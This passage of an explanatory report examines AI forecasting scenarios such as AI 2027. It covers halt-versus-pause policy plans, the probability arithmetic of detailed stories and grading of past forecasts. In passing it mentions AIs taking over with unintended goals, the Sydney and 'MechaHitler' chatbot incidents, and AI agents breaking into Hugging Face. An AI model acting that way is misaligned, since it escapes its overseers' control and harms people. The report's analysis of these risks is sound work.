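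*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but recommends Plan A because it expects a halt to break down, plausibly within a decade or so. By then, alignment researchers would have learned less from working with weaker AIs than under Plan A. Alexander compares a halt with arms control. The last of the START treaties expired in 2026 after decades of agreements, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

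Plan A may not last either, given the authors' estimate of 48%, so the comparison depends partly on what each plan would leave behind. A failed Plan A would leave more knowledge about alignment, but also the computing power that worries Davidson. A halt that also stopped chip production would leave less of both. The authors conclude that the choice depends on how long a deal with China would last and how hard alignment is.

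Soares also asks whether people would stop when the evidence showed they should. Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but in the main story researchers solve it, so governments never have to choose between waiting another twenty years and taking the risk. Plan A also considers a version in which regulators approve flawed safety cases, which is closer to what Soares fears.

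### Why one successful story is not enough

The AI Futures Project concedes that scenario scrutiny has several drawbacks. An author can't naturally write that "with 38% probability" America nationalises AI, so uncertain events look settled. Richard Ngo, who reviewed drafts of *AI 2040*, said it was hard to tell which parts were goals and which the authors had included for realism. A busy policymaker can read a list of principles much faster than a story, and in September 2026 the group added a one-page summary of Plan A.

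Writers can also become too confident. They may still be confused about steps they glossed over, and people tend to think events are more likely when they are easy to imagine (the simulation heuristic). The group thinks the biggest danger may be relying too much on one scenario. It compares its test to requiring a blueprint from a firm that bids for a building contract. The blueprint helps eliminate unrealistic bids, but a firm doesn't deserve the contract just because it submitted one.

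Davidson's objection shows why a policy that succeeds in one future may do harm in another. If an intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. But if a shortage of computing power would otherwise prevent the explosion, a failed deal could create a new danger. The following figures are invented and based on an equal chance that the deal holds or fails.

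| Future | Risk of catastrophe without a deal | Risk if the deal holds | Risk if the deal fails | Average risk with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion likely anyway | 90% | 10% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Explosion unlikely without more computing power | 10% | 5% | 40% | 22.5% |

If the deal holds, the risk is lower than it would have been without one, so a story in which it holds is a success in both futures. But on average, including the cases where it fails, the deal greatly reduces the risk in one future and more than doubles it in the other. In the second future, the deal is worth making only if its chance of failure is below one in seven. Even a carefully written story of success can't be used to estimate that chance.

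Part of a plan may work in more futures than the whole plan does. In August 2026, according to Hamamoto, the group wrote that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and expand it into international coordination, the reverse of the order in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo reasons that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow China too. An American government could start with domestic regulation even if China refused to negotiate.

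Ryan Greenblatt told readers that Plan A would still be useful if governments carried it out partially or badly. Governments also need to know how it would perform if AI develops differently. They can try it in a varied set of scenarios, such as the Government Office for Science's five or those of Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for Future Generations, or have a computer search for conditions in which it fails. Verification research would probably do well in these tests. Plans A and S both need it, and Friedman supports it even though he rejects Plan A's grand bargain. If AI progress stalled, the research would have wasted a few billion dollars, while a decade of international controls on every large data centre would have cost far more.

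## How probable is a detailed scenario, and why does it seem more probable than it is?

By the rules of probability, each step an author adds to a story lowers the limit on how likely the story can be. Yet the added detail often makes the story seem more likely to readers. In psychology experiments since the 1970s, people have judged detailed accounts of an event to be more probable than the event itself.

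### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose there is a 40% chance that China steals an AI model from an American company. Call the theft A and an American cyberattack in reply B. Every future that contains both A and B also contains A, so the probability of both is at most 40%. For the same reason, it can't be higher than the probability of B. This is the *conjunction rule*: P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B). It holds whether or not the events are related.

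Getting an actual figure also requires the *conditional probability* of the attack, written P(B | A), which is the chance of an attack if the theft has happened. If that is 50%, the chance of both is 40% × 50%, or 20%. Each further step multiplies the total by its own conditional probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

Adding a step to a story lowers the story's probability unless the earlier steps make the new one certain, because each step multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Its author can defend every step as likely, but the chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For the story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

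Each 80% in that calculation already takes the earlier steps into account, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But people often estimate each step by itself, and then the chance of all ten also depends on how the steps are related. For example, AI research might turn out to be easy to automate in three-quarters of possible futures, where each of the ten steps has a 95% chance, and hard in the other quarter, where each has a 35% chance. Averaged over all futures, every step still has an 80% chance. But the chance of all ten is 0.75 × 0.95^10 + 0.25 × 0.35^10, or about 45%, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

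One step in a scenario can also make another less likely. Rapid job losses probably make it less likely that governments leave AI companies alone, so the probability of both happening is lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

Extra routes to an outcome make it more probable. If a disaster could happen by five independent routes, each with a 10% probability, the chance of at least one occurring is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A reader who considered five stories and rejected each as improbable could easily miss this. If the routes all depend on the same thing, such as an AI that nobody can control, the total moves back towards 10%.

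A chain of likely steps is much easier to tell as a story than a collection of unlikely routes to the same outcome. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warn that people who use scenarios to judge probability will therefore think a careful plan more likely to succeed than to fail, even when the two are equally probable. The plan succeeds through one sequence of steps that all look likely, but it can fail in dozens of ways, each too unlikely to seem worth describing.

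### Why added detail is persuasive

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

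Some psychologists think that many people who answer this way have understood the question differently, for example by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To try to rule this out, Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the less probable one. Training in statistics helped somewhat, since only 36% of graduate students who had taken statistics courses made the error in a version that used a rating scale.

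Their experiments on forecasts more closely resemble the use of AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

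| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and diplomatic break: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls 30%: 0.36% |

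Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves. This also makes the linguistic objection less convincing here, because someone who had read only about a diplomatic break had no reason to assume it meant a break without an invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the people who read about Poland naturally asked how likely a break would be *if* Russia invaded. That probability is fairly high, and it raised their estimate of the two events together. But the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The forecasters who weren't reminded of Poland may have overlooked a realistic cause and given too low a figure. If so, the other group learned something from the scenario, and the right correction would be to raise the estimate for the break alone.

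Stating a motive can also make an event seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman gave students a description of a businessman with a conviction for smuggling and asked them to rank, by probability, what a police investigation might find. The students ranked "killed one of his employees" higher when the sentence continued "to prevent him from talking to the police", although he could have had other reasons. This is a problem for AI scenarios, because working out the motives of companies and governments is one of the main reasons to write them. A plausible motive helps readers examine a step in the scenario, but it also makes them more likely to overestimate that step's probability.

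Small changes to a question can greatly reduce errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Of the 147 students who answered, 65% made the error of giving the second question a higher figure. The error rate was 31% among students who first estimated how many men were over 55, and 25% among those who answered for 100 men instead of in percentages. With both changes, it was 11%.

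A reader of an AI scenario can do the same by imagining 100 futures that start from today, estimating how many include China stealing a leading model, and then estimating in how many of those the American government responds with a cyberattack. The second number can't be larger than the first, which is much easier to see with counts than with percentages. Still, researchers designed these problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't indicate how often people make such mistakes when they read a real scenario.

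### The effect of imagining an outcome

People sometimes judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. According to Galinsky, Moskowitz and Skurnik, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished remembering examples of an event from imagining one, and called the latter the *simulation heuristic*. Ease of imagining is often a reasonable guide, since probable events tend to be easy to imagine. But an event can also be easy to imagine because someone has just described it.

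In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although the exercise gave neither group new information about the election.

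In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Imagining an outcome can therefore affect one prediction without affecting a closely related one. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome, and their predictions did not differ from those of students who only imagined it. This suggests that imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely even without an argument for it.

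The effect can also apply to a person's own future. Reynolds, a psychologist at Arizona State University, cites a 1982 study by Gregory and colleagues in which people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested became more convinced that it could happen to them.

Someone who has spent an evening reading *AI 2027*, or an afternoon playing the role of one of its governments, has done far more imagining than Carroll's students did. This probably affected their estimates, though we don't know by how much. They may also have learned something, as the forecasters may have from the mention of Poland. It helps to write down an estimate before reading a scenario and, if the estimate rises afterwards, to look for a specific fact or argument that justifies the change.

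### What happens when experts imagine many futures

Since a single vivid story can mislead, it seems natural to read or write several. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this on political and economic experts, collecting their predictions for almost twenty years. He reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a set of notes on the book, describes its distinction between "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ones. Foxes predicted better overall and were more willing to see the case for opposing outcomes.

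Tetlock had experts imagine many possible futures for the Japanese economy and for the possible breakup of Canada, according to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercise, their probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate. Foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected. Hedgehogs were less affected because they tended to dismiss the odd possibilities.

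Tetlock's explanation is that as people consider more specific possibilities, such as Quebec seceding and Alberta then exploring closer ties with the United States, they find it harder to keep the alternatives in mind. Experts assign each possibility a probability while giving it their full attention.

Reducing a total of 158% to 100% would mean cutting the figures by about 37% on average. But dividing each one by 1.58 may not restore a sensible forecast, because some may have risen much more than others. The evidence is also limited to two subjects. If Canada had broken up, the experts who imagined it might have looked far-sighted, though their probabilities would still have been inconsistent.

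Tetlock's result is a warning for anyone who uses a set of AI scenarios. A reader might find each of the ten endings by the Centre for Future Generations quite plausible and give each a 20% probability. Those probabilities would add up to 200%, even before allowing for futures that resemble none of the ten. The reader could avoid this by dividing 100 points among the ten endings and an eleventh option, "something else".

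### Training people to use scenarios

The Good Judgment Project, a research group that included Tetlock, produced a more encouraging result in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group tested two kinds of training. In the first year, which began in September 2011, the group randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

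Scenario training taught people to think of new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, it also covered best and worst cases. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from several sources, and watch for overconfidence.

The forecasters then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Mellers and colleagues graded the answers with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

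Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The table averages the scores of people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts, and people who worked in teams. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
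| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week a question was open. Thinking of more possibilities may help most before much evidence has come in. Probability training helped throughout, and Mellers and colleagues kept only that course for the second year.

This result doesn't contradict Tetlock's. The scenario course warned people not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which is the mistake his experts made. It also warned them against expecting too much change. Imagining more futures seems safer for people who have had these warnings, though the experiment can't separate the effects of the warnings and the imagining.

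Applying the result to AI requires some caution. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, while AI scenarios cover years, and nobody in the experiment wrote a long scenario. Probability training also relies on similar past events. Many prime ministers have lost office, but people disagree about which past events, if any, resemble the arrival of superintelligence.

### One story as a member of a family

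Improbable detail is by itself a weak objection to a scenario, because everything that happens is improbable in detail. One question in the tournament was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the share of past four-month periods in which this had happened, and lowered their estimates as the year went on. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass.

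A scenario written in September that included the fisherman and the broken glass would have had a tiny probability. But it would have been a good example of a deadly confrontation at sea, which had about a one in five chance of happening, so it would have been a mistake to reject the scenario because of the glass.

An AI scenario can likewise stand for a family of futures that share its main events but differ in the details. Suppose the conclusion depends on three developments with conditional probabilities of 70%, 60% and 50%. The family then has a probability of 21%. If the author adds twenty details, each with a 50% chance of being right, the probability of the exact story falls to about one in five million. Both figures are correct, but a reader who cares about the conclusion needs the 21%.

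The conjunction rule is useful to the author because a family of stories is at least as probable as each story in it. Someone who gives one particular route to disaster a 5% chance must give disaster overall at least a 5% chance. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can help to set such bounds and to show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities.

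They also point out that a good forecast has to be informative as well as probable. In their example, "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be more valuable than "between 3% and 12%", even though the narrower range is more likely to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the detail in *AI 2027* on similar grounds. They wanted to be as concrete and quantitative as possible so that people could later evaluate who was right, even though this meant depicting one of many possible futures.

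An author who uses this defence can decide afterwards how large the family was. If the AI arrives five years late, from another country, and does no harm, the author might still claim that the story was broadly right. Readers can reject such a claim only if the author stated beforehand which events the family has to include. The same statement makes it possible to grade a scenario fairly.

Some scenario planners avoid the problem by refusing to give probabilities. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2009) sets out their argument that scenarios represent possible futures, not likely ones, and that managers should treat them all as equally likely and prepare for each. This may stop an organisation from planning only for the future it expects. But treating scenarios as equally likely is itself a judgement about probability. With five mutually exclusive scenarios, it means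 giving each the same probability, at most 20%, even if one requires a technology that may never exist.

Millett also presents the opposing argument, that people can use *Bayesian* probabilities, which express judgement based on stated assumptions and don't require a record of similar events. Using them seems better when preparation is expensive. A government can't spend the same amount on every future it can imagine, and if it gives no probabilities, its budget will imply some anyway.

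### Splitting a claim into too many steps

People who have learned the conjunction rule can make the opposite mistake. For example, someone who doubts that AI will take over most office work by 2035 might list ten things that have to happen first, such as AI becoming reliable enough, electricity supply keeping up, and courts accepting AI-drafted contracts. They give each a 70% chance, which seems generous, and conclude that the claim has a probability of 0.7^10, or less than 3%.

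But the probability of each later step should assume that the earlier ones have happened. If nine of the ten steps have happened, the sceptic has been too pessimistic several times in a row, and AI and its suppliers can evidently overcome obstacles. There is then little reason to think that the tenth still has a 30% chance of failing. If the first step has a 70% chance and each later step has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten happening is 27%, about ten times higher than if each had an independent 70% chance.

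The list may also contain steps that aren't necessary. For example, even if courts reject contracts drafted by an AI, a company could pay one lawyer to sign the AI's contracts instead of paying twenty to draft them. A sceptic who includes such a step mistakes the probability of one route to the outcome for the probability of the outcome.

Small errors in the probability of each step also compound. Someone who cautiously assigns 90% to each of ten steps that really have a 99% chance gets an overall probability of 35%, when the right answer is 90%. With thirty such steps, the result is 4% instead of 74%. A critic can therefore make a claim look absurd by listing more steps, without giving any single figure that looks unreasonable.

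Breaking a claim into steps is still useful, since it helped the students in the health-survey experiment and makes people consider steps they would otherwise skip. One way to catch the error is to also estimate the probability of the whole claim directly, then explain any large gap between the two estimates. The sceptic can also ask what the world would look like if the claim were false. A sceptic who gives the claim a 3% chance is 97% confident that it is false, so they should be able to say what would probably stop AI from taking over the work.

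### The most likely year and the middle year

*AI 2027* is named after its authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians. The median is the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can be years later than the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later dates, as forecasts of AI usually do, because the AI can't arrive before today but could take decades or never arrive.

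The following figures are invented, and describe a forecaster in early 2026.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| Later or never | 42%, with less than 9% in any one year | – |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 76% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of that year. People who hear only "2027" will probably think the forecaster expects the AI by then. Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about modes and medians to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, more than seven months after the title began circulating.

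A story needs a date, and the reason to choose the modal year is that it is the one most likely to be right. With the invented figures in this example, the AI has a 16% chance of arriving in 2027, the modal year, and only a 9% chance of arriving in 2030. The disadvantage is that the modal year is far more likely to be too early than too late. The AI has an 8% chance of arriving before 2027 and a 76% chance of arriving after it or not at all. A reader who has to plan for the AI's arrival needs the whole distribution, or at least the median and some indication of the spread.

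The same problem can arise within a story. Suppose that each of three steps independently has a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two years, and a 30% chance of taking four years. An author who chooses the most likely length for every step will write a story that is much too fast. It will last three years, but the median time for the whole sequence is seven years, and the chance that all three steps take only one year each is 0.4^3, or about 6%.

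The AIs' goals in *AI 2027* are uncertain too. Lifland recalled giving them a probability of 10% or 20%, and by the conjunction rule the full story can't be more probable than that. If the goals had a 15% chance and the year an independent 16% chance, the two together would have a chance of about 2.4%. But AIs might also take over with other unintended goals or in another year. How worried to be about a takeover depends on the total probability of all these futures, and the 2.4% is only a small part of that total.

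## How closely have earlier AI scenarios matched events?

The period covered by Kokotajlo's 2021 story, *What 2026 looks like*, is almost over, and more than half of the period covered by *AI 2027* has passed, so readers can now compare both with what has happened. Kokotajlo wrote the first and led the second, so the results are better evidence about his and his colleagues' forecasting than about AI scenarios in general.

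### *What 2026 looks like*

The story was most accurate about chatbots, though Kokotajlo wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In it, companies turn large models into entertaining but erratic chatbots in 2022, and by 2023 there is enormous hype and investors are funding apps that mostly don't work yet. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a very similar wave of hype and investment. The story also includes exchanges about chatbots' feelings. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, told users about its feelings, and Microsoft quickly restricted it.

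Several developments came sooner than in the story. In the story, an AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most of its human opponents in 2022. The hype fades in 2024 as chatbots run out of new users, whereas ChatGPT kept growing. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026, which is about right, but they develop out of game-playing systems, while the agents that spread in 2025 and 2026 mostly wrote software. The story has nothing like an AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

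The scenario most clearly overestimated AI's power to persuade. In the story, governments and political movements use AI for increasingly powerful propaganda and censorship, and the internet divides along political lines. Kokotajlo has since conceded that "AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared." This was one of the areas where he had no trend to extrapolate.

Most of these claims are too loosely worded to score, and a good match is impressive only if other people at the time expected something else. In 2021, Kokotajlo expected events to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged anyone who held that against him to produce their own equally detailed story, also written in 2021, that had turned out more accurate.

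### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains many more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a *pace-of-progress multiplier* for each of its quantitative predictions for 2025. The multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed of progress in the scenario. If reality takes ten months to reach the point the scenario reached in six and a half, the multiplier is 0.65, or 65%.

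OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly 40% of the scenario's pace. Lifland put the figure at 44%.

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
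| Coding time horizon, against a central run of the authors' April 2025 model | – | – | Pace of 1.04 |
| Coding time horizon, against the graph published with the scenario | – | – | Pace of 0.66 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Far behind |

The *coding time horizon* comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. An AI with an 80% horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The measure has two rows because the published graph contained an error. The same measurements show progress slightly ahead of schedule in one row and a third behind in the other.

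Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most qualitative predictions were on track. They use the 65% figure to adjust their forecasts. In the scenario, takeoff lasts from January to December 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

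The worst result was for *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up the work of the people developing it, where the pace was only 17%. Uplift is very important in *AI 2027* because the takeoff depends on it. But the low figure mostly reflects a mistake about the starting point. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's estimate for early 2025 was too high because it predated a METR study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The group thought uplift had grown considerably during 2025, but from a lower level, and had ended the year about where the scenario placed it at the start.

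### How the averaging changes the total

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. They averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on whether they used means or medians. Without grouping by category, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven ran at 95% of the predicted pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, ran at 55%, the 15 predictions would average about 74%, but the five categories would average 63%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends averaging by category on the grounds that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, so computing power shouldn't dominate the grade. This is a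 good reason, and the method also gave the figure less favorable to the scenario. But another grader could just as reasonably have given uplift half the weight and reported a much lower pace.

The qualitative grades depend even more on judgement. The authors counted the arrival of unreliable but useful AI agents as a success, which seems fair. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found that the lead was more like zero to two months. They had also predicted that chatbots would stop causing incidents as extreme as Sydney unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's Grok chatbot called itself "MechaHitler", but the authors weren't sure whether to count this as a miss because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

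### Grades for 2026

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported a fuller regrading, which put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the choice of metrics and averaging.

The two rounds of grading used different lists of predictions. In August the authors dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had been among the worst misses. They also left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company, for lack of data. So the rise from 65% doesn't measure only how much faster AI was improving.

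Their largest error was now in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, because the survey they had chosen showed no change. They wondered whether they should have picked another measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* objected that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed a recent break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Kokotajlo agreed that people should trust the survey over his impression, but suggested that the item didn't belong in a measure of AI's speed. His argument is reasonable, since public awareness doesn't make AI more capable, but he made it after the prediction had missed, and removing the item would have raised the grade.

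The authors were pleased with the scenario's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation". The mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as it does in the scenario. The authors also doubted that American companies were as secure as they are in the scenario.

Outside readers have done smaller checks. In *tdko's Shortform* (August 2025), a forum user compared OpenAI's new GPT-5 with the published graph. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written that autumn, put reality only about a month behind the scenario. Both checks covered the same few months, but tdko was judging a steep curve, while *Checking in on AI-2027* judged mostly descriptions of products.

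A later check with more data, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), used figures from OpenAI and Google on the research that AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. If these projections came from the published graph, its error explains part of the gap. But horizons estimated from METR's benchmark were also 33 and 41 times as long as the internal figures, so much of the gap comes from the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary research. Naam reports that the gap grew between June and October. This makes the 1.04 for time horizons less impressive, because AI can keep to the scenario's schedule on a benchmark without doing the work that the benchmark is supposed to represent.

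### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The scenario came with a quantitative model of when superhuman coders would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, based on its code as well as its documentation.

The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability to steady doubling, and another 40% or so to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve the second doubling takes about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is

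4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, however short the starting horizon. When one person changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The shape of the curve also makes other disagreements matter very little. One of the two main forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and the other thought 10 years, which is 80 times longer. Counting working hours, these requirements are about 10 and 16 doublings away. With steady doubling, the higher requirement takes 73 months to meet instead of 45, but on the superexponential curve it takes 37 instead of 29, a difference of eight months. These figures leave out any speedup from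 AI doing research.

titotal was surprised that the model treated the 10% as certain, given how much depends on it. The model also treated the 15-minute starting value as certain, though METR's measurements have wide error bars. titotal found the arguments for the curve weak too. One was that the delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it had shrunk. But that would make the true rate of improvement slower than release dates suggest, because earlier systems would have been finished longer before release than recent ones. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

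titotal then ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. Its formula for how much AI speeds up research implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated 3–30%. With the speedups included, the median superexponential curve did not match METR's historical data. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal showed that two different curves with three parameters each fit them about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

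The second method, which the authors preferred, began by estimating when AI would match the best humans on a set of research engineering tasks. The documentation described fitting a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the fit had informed those dates. titotal also found that neither method had produced the graph published with the scenario. Lifland plotted real runs of the model beside the graph and agreed that the graph wasn't representative. The 2026 grading has two time-horizon figures because of this graph.

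Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and Lifland's revised model put a range on the 10%. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, then changed this to say it plausibly would. The replacement model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, a part of the old model that titotal had criticised.

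The authors' more basic reply was that they had formed their views and mostly finished the story before METR published its time horizons, so the story did not rest on extrapolating them. Errors in the model therefore barely weaken the story. The model also gave the story little independent support, though the website calls the scenario "research-backed" and many readers probably thought the date was based on the graphs.

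Lifland and Kokotajlo called their forecast the best available and invited others to improve on it. titotal declined to offer a rival model and instead recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that such plans are hard to make without at least a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

### The forecasts since then

During 2025 the authors moved their forecasts to later dates, and during 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. The table gives their median forecasts for the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

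| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the first shift mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

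The August forecasts relied mostly on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder arrives in May 2028. If current uplift is instead 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured, the date moves to about May 2029. If it is 4, the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the date moves to about September 2027.

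Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him similar dates. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also clarified in August that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Some earlier forecasts had not assumed this, so the rows of the table aren't strictly comparable.

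In November the forecasts changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a speedup that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. All the authors now expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

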